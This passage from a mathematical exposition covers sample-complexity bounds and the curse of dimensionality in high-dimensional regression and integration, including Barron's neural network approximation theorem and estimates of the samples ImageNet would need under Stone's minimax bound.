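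Finding the directions also takes data. A direction in a hundred dimensions has 99 free parameters, and specifying them to accuracy ε takes about 99 · log(1/ε) units of information, or 228 at ε = 0.1. The Lipschitz curve along that direction takes only about 10. By the entropy equation, one ridge function with an unknown direction therefore needs about 24,000 samples, nearly all of them to determine the direction. This is again a feasible number. It is harder to guarantee that the search will succeed, and Friedman and Stuetzle say that theirs may stop at a local optimum.

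They also note that the method fails on functions that vary equally strongly in all directions, which need many ridge functions. Andrew Barron answered the question of how many are needed, and for which f, for neural networks.

### Barron's approximation theorem

A neural network with one hidden layer of N units computes

f_N(x) = c₀ + c₁φ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nφ(a_N·x + b_N),

where φ is a fixed sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is a sum of ridge functions that all have the same shape. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, asked how fast the error can fall as N grows.

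His condition on f uses the Fourier transform, which writes f as a superposition of waves. The wave with frequency vector ω has amplitude |f̂(ω)|, and Barron requires the constant

C = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω

to be finite. Amplitude times frequency is the steepest slope of a wave, so C adds up the steepest slopes of all the waves in f. It follows that f is Lipschitz with constant C. The converse fails, since the waves in a Lipschitz function may largely cancel, leaving f with a gentle slope and an enormous C.

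For inputs in the unit ball, with any distribution, Barron proved that some network with N units has

squared error ≤ (2C)²/N.

A note added in proof improves this to C²/N. With C = 1, a hundred units are enough for ε = 0.1. The dimension does not appear in the bound, but each unit has d + 2 parameters. For d = 100, the network therefore has about 10,000 parameters.

The proof first writes f − f(0) as an average of waves, each weighted in proportion to its amplitude times its frequency. After rescaling, every wave has slope at most C along its own direction. On an interval of length 2, such a wave rises and falls by at most 2C in total, so a staircase with total step height 2C can approximate it as closely as desired. A very steep sigmoid is nearly a step, so f − f(0) is a limit of weighted averages of single sigmoid units, each with height at most 2C.

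The rest of the proof uses random sampling. If we draw N units at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, their plain average has the right expected value at every x and a variance of at most (2C)²/N. The mean squared error over the random draws is therefore at most (2C)²/N, and at least one draw of N units must have an error no larger than that mean. Barron credits this argument to Bernard Maurey. Just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, the number of units needed for a given accuracy does not depend on how many candidate units there are.

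Sampling only shows that a good network exists. A greedy argument due to Lee Jones builds one unit by unit. Write e for the squared error so far and b for a bound on the size of a unit. Shrink the current network by a factor α and add a new unit with weight 1 − α. For the best new unit, the squared error is at most

α²e + (1 − α)²b².

The best choice is α = b²/(b² + e), which gives a new error e′ with

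1/e′ ≥ 1/e + 1/b².

So each unit adds at least 1/b² to the reciprocal of the error, and after N units the error is at most b²/N. Barron's version allows a small inaccuracy at every step. The search for each new unit still has many local optima, but it covers only that unit's parameters instead of every unit's at once.

### Fixed bases on the same class

Polynomials, splines and Fourier series also approximate f by a sum of N terms, but they fix the terms in advance and adjust only the coefficients. Barron proved that on his class this is much worse. Whatever N functions one fixes, some f in the class has a root-mean-square error of at least

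κ · (C/d) · N^(−1/d)

on the unit cube, where κ is a universal constant. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many terms. For the network bound, it takes four times as many units.

The cause is the number of waves. In a hundred dimensions, 161,700 waves have frequency one in exactly three coordinates and zero in the others. They are equally steep, so if the class contains one of them it contains them all. They are also mutually orthogonal, so combinations of N fixed functions capture, on average over any 2N of them, at most half of a wave's squared size, and therefore cannot approximate them all closely. A network can turn its units towards whichever wave is present, but a kernel method cannot because its features do not adapt to the outputs.

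The lower bound is more informative about the rate than about the size of the error. Barron guarantees only that κ is at least about 1/214, so for C = 1 and d = 100 the guaranteed minimum error is below 0.0001. The bound rules out ordinary accuracies for fixed bases only when C is many times larger than d.

### From hidden units to samples

The approximation theorem assumes that f is known. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the cost of estimating the network from n samples with bounded outputs. Up to constants, the squared error is at most

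C²/N + (N·d/n) · log n.

The first term is the approximation error. The second is the estimation error, which is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. More units reduce one and increase the other, and the best choice, N of order C·(n/(d log n))^(1/2), gives

squared error of order C · ((d/n) · log n)^(1/2).

To reach accuracy ε, the sample size must satisfy n/log n ≈ C²d/ε⁴. (On the cube, C weights each wave by the sum of the absolute coordinates of ω instead of the length of ω.) The following sample sizes are for ε = 0.1, with C and all other constants set to 1:

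| Class | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All Lipschitz functions | 10^12 | 10^102 |
| Additive, Lipschitz components | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One Lipschitz ridge function, unknown direction | 3,100 | 24,000 |
| Barron's class, from his upper bound | 1.4 million | 17 million |

Seventeen million samples is a lot, but people have collected data sets of that size.

The estimator minimises the error over all networks of a given size, and Barron did not know whether any algorithm could do this in time polynomial in d. Juditsky and Delyon (2000), in *On Minimax Prediction for Nonparametric Autoregressive Models*, replaced the search with a convex problem by laying a fine grid over the possible frequencies and fitting only the weights. The number of grid points is a power of n with an exponent proportional to d, so the running time is polynomial in n for fixed d but grows exponentially with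 d. Their squared error is of order (log n/n)^(1/2), and they show that no estimator does essentially better on their class, which bounds the sum of the amplitudes and restricts high frequencies only loosely. This lower bound holds even for functions of one variable.

### How large the constant can be

The rate n^(−1/2) does not depend on d, but C may. Barron acknowledged this and gave examples of both cases. A ridge function has the same C in every dimension, while the bell curve exp(−|x|²/2) has C of at most √d. Another example takes an entire signal as its input, so d is infinite, but C is still at most 1. This function is a bell curve whose curvatures at the origin sum to 1 over all directions, so it can vary strongly in only a few of them.

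For most functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, on the other hand, C grows exponentially with d. The same happens for many products of one-variable functions, where the calculation is short. The Fourier transform of a product g(x₁)·g(x₂)·…·g(x_d) is the product of the separate transforms. If the absolute amplitudes in g add up to 1.2, then C is at least 1.2^(d−1) times the value of C for g alone. At d = 100 that factor is about 7 × 10^7. If C is 1 for g, the bound C²/N then calls for about 5 × 10^17 units to reach ε = 0.1, and the sample size is far larger still. The bell curve is also a product, but its amplitudes add up to exactly 1, and 1 to any power is 1. (On a bounded region one may change f outside the region to lower C. Barron left open how to find the best such change.)

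Ordinary smoothness guarantees a finite C only if the required number of derivatives grows with the dimension d. Barron showed that C is finite if f has continuous partial derivatives of order d/2 + 2, rounded down, or order 52 for 100 inputs. Even then, C can be exponentially large in d, because his bound on C sums over exponentially many partial derivatives.

### Minimax rates for Barron-type classes

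Later work made the connection with smoothness exact. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, study a close relative of Barron's class: all infinitely wide one-layer networks whose output weights have total absolute size at most 1. The units are ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The metric entropy of this class is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), and the entropy equation gives a minimax squared error of order

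n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

The exponent is 0.8 for one input, 0.565 for ten and 0.507 for a hundred, and it approaches ½ as d grows. Barron's n^(−1/2) rate was therefore nearly optimal in high dimension but slower than the optimal rate in low dimension.

Putting s = (d+3)/2 into Stone's exponent 2s/(2s+d) gives (d+3)/(2d+3). Yang and Zhou also prove that every Hölder function with smoothness above (d+3)/2 belongs to the class, up to a scale factor that depends on d and s. Barron's rate is therefore the same as the one Stone's formula already gave for smoothness that grows in proportion to dimension. The class is still an improvement because it also contains much rougher functions. A single ReLU unit, for example, has a kink and is only Lipschitz, yet it belongs to the class in every dimension.

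Yang and Zhou then fit one-layer ReLU networks by least squares and, up to logarithmic factors, reach Stone's rate on Lipschitz functions and the faster rate on the Barron-type class. With a million samples, a hundred input variables and the constants set to 1, the squared error is 0.76 for Lipschitz functions and 0.0009 for the Barron-type class. The prescribed numbers of units are about 760,000 and 900, respectively. The faster rate therefore depends on the class f belongs to, and using a neural network does not guarantee it.

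The learning rule may matter even less than this suggests. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a computationally infeasible rule that chooses the weights of a deep ReLU network uniformly at random among all settings that fit noiseless data. For Barron-type functions and a fixed width, the squared error falls with the same exponent as Yang and Zhou's minimax rate. The bound also contains the square of the function's Barron norm, which is related to C, so when that norm is exponentially large, the bound guarantees a small error only with exponentially many samples.

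Each of these faster rates requires assuming that effects add up, that only a few directions matter, or that C is moderate. Barron defended the last assumption by arguing that functions in science and engineering are often built from simpler ones by sums, products and compositions, which can keep C under control. Later work studied compositions in their own right. A statistician cannot prove any of these assumptions from smoothness alone, but can detect a bad one from prediction error on fresh data. In Friedman and Stuetzle's product example, the noise variance is 0.04. An additive model's squared prediction error would level off at about 0.15, while a sum of two ridge functions can get as close to 0.04 as the sample size allows.

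## How large the bound is at a fixed accuracy, 1959 to 2026

The sample sizes in the earlier tables come from setting constants to 1, so in high dimension they can be off by dozens of powers of ten in either direction. A rate describes how the error falls as n grows with d fixed, but the practical question is usually how many samples are needed to reach a fixed ε when d is large.

### Bakhvalov's theorem and its constants

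Bakhvalov's 1959 theorem is about integration. An algorithm evaluates f exactly at n points of the unit cube and estimates the average of f over the cube. If all partial derivatives of f up to order k are at most 1 in absolute value, the number of evaluations needed for a worst-case error ε satisfies

c · ε^(−d/k) ≤ n ≤ C · ε^(−d/k),

where c and C depend on d and k. Novak (2023), in *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration*, points out that nothing follows from this about n when ε is fixed and d is large, because the constant in Bakhvalov's lower bound tends to zero as d grows. If c were 10^(−d), for example, the lower bound at k = 1 and ε = 0.1 would be 10^(−d) · 10^d = 1 evaluation in every dimension. According to Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2018), in *Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces*, the best available c was exponentially small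 in d until 2014, and the best available C was exponentially large.

The proof of Stone's bound has the same weakness. For functions of slope at most 1, the tallest bump that fits into a cubic cell is a pyramid whose height at each point is the distance to the nearest face. In 100 dimensions, almost every point of a cube is very close to some face, so the pyramid is low almost everywhere, and its root-mean-square height is only 0.007 times the width of the cell. With bumps this low, the proof's lower bound on the error is never above 0.005, however few samples there are, so at ε = 0.1 it gives no lower bound on the number of samples. It does give one at ε = 0.001. With five cells along each axis and noise of standard deviation 1, it shows that about 10^75 samples still leave a worst-case error of roughly 0.001. Nobody could collect that many samples, but the formula with its constant set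 to 1 gives a far larger number, 10^306.

### Normalisation and the constant predictor

How hard the problem is at ε = 0.1 also depends on how much the functions vary in the first place. Suppose that f is Lipschitz with constant L, so that its slope in any direction (its Euclidean slope) is at most L, and that the inputs are uniform on the unit cube. Write f as a sum of waves

cos(πk₁x₁) · cos(πk₂x₂) · … · cos(πk_d x_d),

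where the k's are whole numbers from zero up, and let a_k be the coefficient of each wave after scaling it to root-mean-square size 1. The wave with all k's equal to zero is constant, and its coefficient is the mean of f. The variance of f is the sum of a_k² over the other waves. Differentiating a wave brings out its frequency, so the mean squared slope of f is

π² · Σ |k|² a_k², with |k|² = k₁² + … + k_d².

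This is at most L². Every non-constant wave has |k|² ≥ 1, and therefore

variance of f ≤ L²/π².

This is the Poincaré inequality for the cube, and it does not depend on d. A predictor that always returns the mean of f has a root-mean-square error of at most L/π, or 0.32 for L = 1. If the noise has standard deviation 1, averaging 53 outputs estimates the mean well enough to keep the error within 0.35 in any dimension. For the same accuracy at d = 100, the formula with its constant set to 1 gives 3 × 10^46 samples.

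The calculation extends to smaller errors. The waves with |k|² above some whole number m contribute at most L²/(π²(m+1)) to the variance, so an estimator can drop them and estimate only the remaining coefficients. The average of output times wave is an unbiased estimate of each one. If |f| ≤ 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, each estimated coefficient adds at most 2/n to the squared error. In 100 dimensions, 5,051 waves have |k|² ≤ 2, and about 2 × 10^13 have |k|² ≤ 10. For L = 1 this gives:

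| ε, for d = 100 | Formula with its constant set to 1 | Samples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 × 10^46 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 2 × 10^71 | 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | 10^102 | 5 × 10^16 |

For a fixed slope L and accuracy ε, the number of waves grows like d^m when d is large, with m about (L/(πε))². This growth is polynomial in d, so these functions do not suffer from the curse of dimensionality in the strict sense, although a polynomial of degree ten still grows quickly. The growth becomes exponential when ε shrinks in proportion to L/√d, because m is then proportional to d. This is consistent with Stone's theorem, which applies to fixed d as n goes to infinity.

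If "slope at most 1" instead refers to each partial derivative separately, the Euclidean slope can be as large as √d. For instance, the sum x₁ + … + x_d has all partial derivatives equal to 1 and a standard deviation of √(d/12), which is 2.9 for d = 100 and 8.1 for d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image. The guarantee for the constant predictor weakens to √d/π. The wave estimator fails too, because at ε = 0.1 it would have to keep all waves with |k|² up to about 10d, of which there are more than 2^d. Most of the theorems below use this second normalisation and also require |f| ≤ 1, so always answering zero has an error of at most 1.

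### Fooling functions

For integration at points fixed in advance, even very gentle slopes don't prevent the curse. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, give a short proof for functions satisfying

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ the largest coordinate difference between x and z,

a stricter condition than Euclidean slope at most 1. Given any n evaluation points, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of them, measured by the largest coordinate difference. Both f and −f are in the class and are zero at every evaluation point, so, as in Bakhvalov's argument, the algorithm cannot tell them apart. For one of them, its error is at least the integral of f.

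To bound that integral, put a cube of side a = (1/(2n))^(1/d) around each evaluation point. Together the n cubes have a volume of at most ½. On the rest of the unit cube, f is at least a/2, so its integral is at least a/4, which gives

error ≥ (1/8) · n^(−1/d), and hence n ≥ (1/(8ε))^d.

At ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the last expression is 1.25^100, or about five billion evaluations, but the true number is much larger. In 1979, A. G. Sukharev found the exact minimum error for grids of m points along each axis. *Optimal Quadrature and the Curse of Dimensionality for a Veronese Class* (Novak and Sengelen Sevim, 2026) restates it as d/(d+1) · 1/(2m). Four points per axis give an error of 0.124 and five give 0.099, so reaching ε = 0.1 takes between 4^100 ≈ 10^60 and 5^100 ≈ 10^70 evaluations. The formula ε^(−d) gives 10^100. All three calculations use the same rate n^(−1/d) and differ only in a constant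 factor in the error, but at d = 100 that difference changes the number of evaluations by a factor of up to 8^100.

The fooling function looks odd to a statistician. With Euclidean slope 1, d = 100 and a single evaluation point at the centre of the cube, it is the distance to the centre. This distance averages 2.9 over the cube with a standard deviation of only 0.13, so the function is almost constant except near the centre, where it falls to zero. Adding evaluation points barely helps, because any set of fewer than 2 × 10^39 points leaves more than half the cube at a distance of more than 1 from every point.

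Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2018) considered functions on the unit cube with |f| ≤ 1 and Euclidean slope at most L, where L may change with d. They showed in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* that deterministic integration suffers from the curse exactly when L·√d does not tend to zero. Distances in the cube are of order √d, so if L·√d does tend to zero, f hardly changes between any two points and one evaluation is enough. The curse already occurs with a slope limit of 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The constant predictor, however, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.03 at that slope.

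### Bounded partial derivatives of order k

For half a century, it remained open whether Bakhvalov's own classes require a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with d. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012) proved that for every fixed k the number is at least c·(1+γ)^d once ε is small enough, for some positive c and γ. The fooling function again starts from the distance to the evaluation points, which has kinks. Replacing its value at each point with the average over a small ball around that point smooths the function, and each repetition adds one derivative. If the ball is small enough, the result is still zero at the evaluation points and large on most of the cube.

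Hinrichs and colleagues later found the right order of growth by changing the shape of the ball. For each fixed k and all ε below ½, they proved that

(c₁ · d/ε)^(d/k) ≤ n ≤ (c₂ · d/ε)^(d/k),

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on k. The extra factor d comes from geometry. Their ball contains all points whose coordinate differences from the centre add up to at most ρ, which is the natural distance when each partial derivative has its own bound. Its volume is (2ρ)^d/d!, or roughly (2eρ/d)^d. Unless ρ is proportional to d, such balls are too small to cover much of the cube without an enormous number of them.

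A grid attains the upper bound. Novak observes that grids are nearly optimal for these classes, although people often call them bad in high dimension. He suggests that the classes may be too large or the error criterion too strict.

The lower bound has explicit constants, so it can be calculated for specific cases. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10^194 evaluations when k = 1, far above the 10^100 from ε^(−d/k). When k = 2 it is 10^29, below the 10^50 from the formula. The curse of dimensionality still applies when k = 3, but the bound is then less than one evaluation, and at this accuracy it becomes informative only once d reaches about 1,200.

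### Infinitely smooth functions

One might hope to escape by letting k grow without limit. Novak and Woźniakowski (2009), in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*, considered functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1. In any fixed dimension, the error of the best method falls faster than every power of n. Yet for uniform approximation, where the error is the largest gap between f and its estimate anywhere in the cube, they proved that

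n ≥ 2^⌊d/2⌋ for every ε below 1,

where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This is 10^15 for d = 100 and 10^118 for d = 784. With fewer measurements, no method has a smaller worst-case error than returning zero.

The proof needs a large family of functions whose derivatives never exceed the functions themselves in maximum absolute value. A straight line ax + b on an interval of length 2 has this property, since it changes by 2|a| and so must reach at least |a| in absolute value. The interval from 0 to 1 is too short, but the sum x₁ + x₂ ranges over an interval of length 2. Novak and Woźniakowski therefore pair up the coordinates and take all linear combinations of products in which each pair sum appears at most once. These functions form a space of dimension 2^⌊d/2⌋. If n is smaller than this, then by linear algebra some nonzero function in the space vanishes at all n evaluation points. Scaled to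 a maximum absolute value of 1, it belongs to the class, and so does its negative. The argument also covers methods that use linear measurements other than function values, such as averages or Fourier coefficients.

Integration was harder to settle, because a function can have a large maximum and still a small integral. Wojtaszczyk (2003), in *Multivariate integration in C^\infty([0,1]^d) is not strongly tractable*, proved that no bound independent of d holds for the number of evaluations, but left open whether that number grows polynomially or exponentially. Krieg and Ullrich still listed this question as open in February 2026. Later that year, Esra Sengelen Sevim proved the curse of dimensionality with a lower bound that grows by a factor of about 1.1055 per dimension. In November, Novak and Sengelen Sevim determined the exact minimum error for a subclass.

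Their answer can be described with a coin that lands tails with probability p = ½ − sin(½) ≈ 0.0206 and is tossed d times. The minimum error with n evaluations is the total probability of all sequences of tosses except the n most likely ones.

To see where the coin comes from, start with the form of the functions in the subclass:

f(x) = z(x)ᵀ M z(x),

where z(x) is a unit vector with 2^d entries, made of products of sines and cosines, and M is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. After n evaluations, at least 2^d − n directions are perpendicular to every z(x) that the algorithm has used. Let M be the projection onto those directions. Then f is zero at every evaluation point and nowhere negative. Integrating it amounts to giving each direction a weight, and the weights are the probabilities of the coin sequences. An algorithm can at best remove the n largest ones.

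Counting likely sequences is a standard problem in data compression. About e^(Hd) sequences carry most of the probability, where H is the entropy of one toss, here 0.1003. The base is e^0.1003 ≈ 1.1055. (The exact result lets the algorithm evaluate f outside the cube as well. Restricting it to the cube, or enlarging the subclass to all infinitely smooth functions, can only increase the error, so the numbers remain valid as lower bounds.)

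The base alone gives 1.1055^100 ≈ 22,600 evaluations for d = 100 and 1.4 × 10^34 for d = 784. It is a rough guide at d = 100, because the true count also includes a factor that grows exponentially in √d. For d = 100, Novak and Sengelen Sevim's exact formula gives about 2,100 evaluations for an error of ½ and 2.3 million for an error of 0.1. A computer can easily do either, so although this problem suffers from the curse of dimensionality, the effect is mild at d = 100.

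How the derivatives are bounded matters even for infinitely differentiable functions. The product x₁x₂…x_d has all its partial derivatives between 0 and 1, yet at the corner where every coordinate is 1 its slope along the diagonal is √d, or 28 for d = 784. Hinrichs and colleagues showed that the number of evaluations needed is no longer exponential in d and 1/ε if derivatives in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes, must be at most 1. By contrast, Krieg and Ullrich describe a class of trigonometric functions, each with frequency at most one in every coordinate, for which Jan Vybíral proved that 2^(d−1) evaluations, or 6 × 10^29 for d = 100, are needed to get the error below 0.71.

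### Which bounds apply to noisy random samples

All the integration bounds above are for deterministic algorithms. Averaging f over n random points gives a root-mean-square error of at most n^(−1/2) whenever |f| ≤ 1, whatever the dimension or smoothness. For ε = 0.1 that means 100 points, compared with at least 2.3 million for a deterministic rule in 100 dimensions. The deterministic bounds don't apply here because the fooling function depends on the evaluation points, and f is now fixed before the points are drawn. Bakhvalov also found the best rate for randomised integration, n^(−k/d−1/2). Smoothness contributes only k/d to the exponent, or 0.02 for k = 2 and d = 100.

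Comparisons of deterministic and random integration points often confuse worst-case error with root-mean-square error. In *A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules*, Nuyens (2026) warns of this problem in the usual claim that well-chosen deterministic points give an error of order 1/n, against n^(−1/2) for random ones. The claim also leaves out constants that depend on d.

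Regression is harder than integration because the learner must estimate the whole function. A randomised algorithm with access to exact values could draw its points at random and add noise to the outputs itself, so noisy random samples are never more useful than exact values. Any lower bound for randomised algorithms therefore holds for regression too, but a bound that covers only deterministic algorithms may not. The integration results of Hinrichs and colleagues and of Sengelen Sevim are of this second kind, since under noise of standard deviation σ the plain average still has a squared error of at most (1 + σ²)/n.

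The bound for uniform approximation still holds in a weaker form. Krieg and Ullrich cite a 2017 dissertation by Robert Kunsch that proved the curse of dimensionality for infinitely smooth functions, even when the algorithm is randomised and can take arbitrary linear measurements. The curse therefore holds with noise, but only for the maximum error.

Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, take Novak and Woźniakowski's theorem as a limit on learning from samples, and they too require uniform accuracy. One of their examples shows how much this requirement matters. They consider functions on the unit sphere that are zero except on a cap, the part of the sphere where a·x ≥ ½ for some unit vector a, and that rise to 1 at the cap's centre. The fraction of the sphere that a cap covers shrinks exponentially with the dimension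 and is less than four millionths in 100 dimensions. Unless the number of samples is exponentially large, some cap therefore contains none of them, and its function gives the same data as the zero function. In 100 dimensions, predicting zero everywhere gives a maximum error of 1 but a root-mean-square error below 0.002.

For root-mean-square error, the results depend on the function class. Krieg and Ullrich give an example in which random sampling removes the curse of dimensionality. The functions can be differentiated once in each coordinate, including in several coordinates together (such as x₁, x₂ and x₃), and the mean squares of all these derivatives add up to at most 1. Deterministic methods need exponentially many function values in d, but with random points and exact values, on the order of d^q samples are enough, where q = ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.1 and with the constant set to 1, this is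 about 40,000 samples for d = 100 and 4.6 million for d = 784.

The curse of dimensionality remains in another class, where the root-mean-square size of every derivative, instead of its maximum, is at most 1. Novak and Woźniakowski noted that their method also works for this class, and Krieg and Ullrich give the resulting bound as 2^⌊d/24⌋ function values. This bound carries over to regression. The proof supplies a space of N = 2^⌊d/24⌋ dimensions in which every function of root-mean-square size 1 belongs to the class. If the target is drawn uniformly at random from these functions, exact values at n points determine at most n of its N coordinates, which on average hold at most a fraction n/N of its squared size. The expected squared error of any estimator is therefore at least 1 − n/N, with or without noise. For d = 784, N is 2^32, so two billion samples still leave an expected squared error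 of at least ½, half that of always predicting zero. For d = 100, N is only 16, so the bound falls to zero at 16 samples.

In *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Supervised Learning of Smooth Regression Functions*, Liitiäinen (2011) worked directly on regression and proved lower bounds on the error for infinitely differentiable functions in terms of sample size and dimension. The bounds show that the curse is a serious problem for non-linear functions when there is no prior knowledge. Liitiäinen also speculated, counterintuitively, that learning may sometimes become feasible as the dimension goes to infinity. The Poincaré inequality makes this plausible for functions of bounded Euclidean slope, because their variance does not grow with d, while distances in the cube do.

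### How many samples it takes before smoothness helps

Under Stone's formula, with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, increasing the smoothness s from 1 to 10 reduces the required sample size from 10^102 to 10^12. Cabannes and Vigogna (2023), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Leverage Smoothness?*, doubt that such a reduction is available at realistic sample sizes. Using high-order smoothness seems to require estimating high-order derivatives, which requires enough samples close to one another. They derived new lower bounds on the error that formalize this intuition, and argued that constants and the early phase of learning, before the asymptotic rate sets in, dominate in practice.

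Counting coefficients gives a sense of the scale. Stone's local polynomial estimator needs at least as many samples in each neighbourhood as its polynomial has coefficients, and a polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has (d+ℓ)!/(d!·ℓ!) of them:

| Degree ℓ | Smoothness s it can use | Coefficients, d = 100 | Coefficients, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 2 | 101 | 785 |
| 2 | up to 3 | 5,151 | 308,505 |
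| 3 | up to 4 | 176,851 | 81 million |

Fitting a single quadratic to the whole cube in 100 dimensions therefore takes at least 5,151 samples, which is easy to collect. Reducing the error by fitting separate quadratics in cells half as wide takes 5,151 samples in each of 2^100 cells, or about 6.5 × 10^33 in total. For s = 10, the polynomial has degree 9 and about 4 × 10^12 coefficients, so the 10^12 samples in Stone's formula are too few to fit even one.

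## Image recognition set against the bound, 2012 to 2023

In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Random guessing has a top-5 error of 99.5%. AlexNet's was about 15%, and those of the 2016 and 2017 winners were 2.99% and 2.25%.

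These networks took tens of thousands of pixel values per photograph as input. Speech recognition also worked with high-dimensional data. Zhang and colleagues mention a word error rate of 5.15% after training on about 1,000 hours of English speech, sampled 16,000 times a second. Dividing that audio into ten-second clips would give 360,000 examples with 160,000 coordinates each.

Statisticians who knew Stone's theorem had reason to be puzzled. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, remarked that the sample sizes in deep learning, though huge, are far too small to make up for the theorem's slow rates. Zhang and colleagues gave a numerical version of this argument in 2023.

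### The arithmetic for ImageNet

They count 224 × 224 = 50,176 inputs for a photograph, compare the minimax bound with the 1.2 million training images, and conclude that the bound is far beyond practical limits. (With three colour values per pixel, the count is 150,528.) They do not evaluate the bound, but it takes one line. With s = 1, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1,

n = 0.1^(−(2 + 50,176)) = 10^50178,

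or 10^150530 with colour. One can also fix n and solve for the error that 1.2 million images should leave:

ε = (1.2 × 10^6)^(−1/50,178) ≈ 0.9997.

According to the formula, then, the networks should have learned next to nothing.

In theory, more smoothness would close the gap. For 1.2 million images to give ε = 0.1, the exponent 2 + d/s must be 6.08, so d/s must be about 4.1 and s about 12,300 (36,900 with colour). Nobody has a reason to believe that a labelling function is this smooth, and Stone's estimator could not use that much smoothness anyway, since even a quadratic in 50,176 variables has 1.26 billion coefficients, about a thousand for every training image.

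To get from this arithmetic to a conflict with experience, one needs five assumptions that Stone's theorem does not supply:

- The constant that the calculation sets to 1 is not tiny in reality.
- A root-mean-square error of 0.1 is comparable to a top-5 error of 2.25%.
- Choosing a category is as hard as estimating a function.
- Photographs fill the 50,176-dimensional cube.
- The function from photographs to labels is as hard to learn as an arbitrary member of the class.

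### The constant and the accuracy

The exact size of 10^50178 means very little, because the constant depends heavily on how one limits the slope. Suppose for now that the photographs are spread evenly over the cube and that a yes-or-no question splits them into two equal groups. The labels then have a standard deviation of about ½, so by the Poincaré inequality the Euclidean slope must reach at least 1.57 somewhere. If the slope is limited to 1.6, the earlier calculation with waves shows that about 10^47 samples are enough for ε = 0.15. This is an upper bound on the number needed, so it doesn't prove that 1.2 million samples are too few, but it also gives no reason to expect them to be enough.

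If the limits apply to each partial derivative separately, the constant does not bring the required number of samples within reach. Krieg and Ullrich's bound for functions whose derivatives of every order have root-mean-square size at most 1 involves the number 2^⌊d/24⌋, which is about 10^629 for a photograph. For a random target in the space behind that bound, practically all of the squared error remains after 1.2 million samples. The number of samples actually needed may therefore be tens of thousands of powers of ten below the formula and still be far too large to collect.

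To convert a classifier's error rate to ε, suppose that the photograph determines the answer to a yes-or-no question, so that f is always 0 or 1. A classifier that errs on a fraction r of the photographs then estimates f with squared error r, so ε = √r. An error rate of 2.25% corresponds to ε = 0.15, for which the formula gives 10^41342 samples. At ε = 0.9 it still gives 10^2296.

An error of ε = 0.1 is far too lax for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Consider the function that is 1 on photographs of one breed of dog and 0 on all others. If the categories are equally common, a program that always returns 0 has a squared error of 0.001 on this function, or ε = 0.03, without having learned anything. A program that named a single category and was wrong 2.25% of the time would have a root-mean-square error of 0.007, averaged over the 1,000 functions. The top-5 rule is more forgiving, since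 it allows four wrong names alongside the right one, but no reasonable conversion from top-5 error to ε brings the number of samples the formula requires anywhere near a million.

### Classification with a margin

Choosing a category is easier than estimating a function, because an estimate can be far off and still fall on the right side of ½. Audibert and Tsybakov worked out how much easier in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* (2007). Their labels are 0 or 1, and η(x) is the probability of a 1 given the input x. The best possible classifier predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least ½. They measure any other classifier by its excess risk, which is its error rate minus that of the best classifier.

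A plug-in classifier estimates η and answers 1 wherever the estimate is at least ½. If η is s-smooth and one assumes nothing more, the excess risk of the best classifier falls as n^(−s/(2s+d)), the same rate as the unsquared error in regression. The improvement comes from a margin condition, which limits how often η comes close to ½:

P(0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C₀ · t^α for all t > 0.

The larger α is, the rarer the doubtful cases. Suppose the estimate of η is within δ of the truth everywhere. It can then give the wrong answer only where η is within δ of ½, which happens with probability at most C₀δ^α. In such a place a wrong answer raises the chance of error by at most 2δ, because the best answer is nearly a coin toss too. The excess risk is therefore at most 2C₀δ^(1+α). With a more careful version of this argument, Audibert and Tsybakov obtain the rate

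n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+d)),

and they prove that no classifier does better when αs ≤ d. Their result requires an input density bounded away from zero and infinity on the region where the inputs lie.

The dimension is still in the denominator, and α is ordinarily too small to cancel it. If a smooth η crosses ½ inside the region that the inputs cover, it must take values close to ½ around the crossing. Audibert and Tsybakov show that this forces α ≤ 1 when s ≥ 1. At α = 1, the excess risk falls at the same rate as the squared error in regression. For s = 1 and an excess error of 2.25%, the formula gives 10^41342 samples, compared with 10^82684 without the margin condition.

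Photographs may well be a better case than this. People rarely hesitate between a violin and a fire engine, so η may stay near 0 or 1 on nearly every photograph. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that when η never comes within some fixed distance t₀ of ½, the excess risk falls exponentially, as C₄ · exp(−C₅n). A gap with no inputs between the two classes is enough to make this possible. But C₅ depends on d, so the exponential rate does not by itself remove the curse of dimensionality. In the proof, C₅ contains the factor h^d, where h is the width of the neighbourhoods over which the classifier averages. For h = ½ and d = 50,176, that factor is below 10^(−15104), and the exponential fall starts only when n is large enough to offset it.

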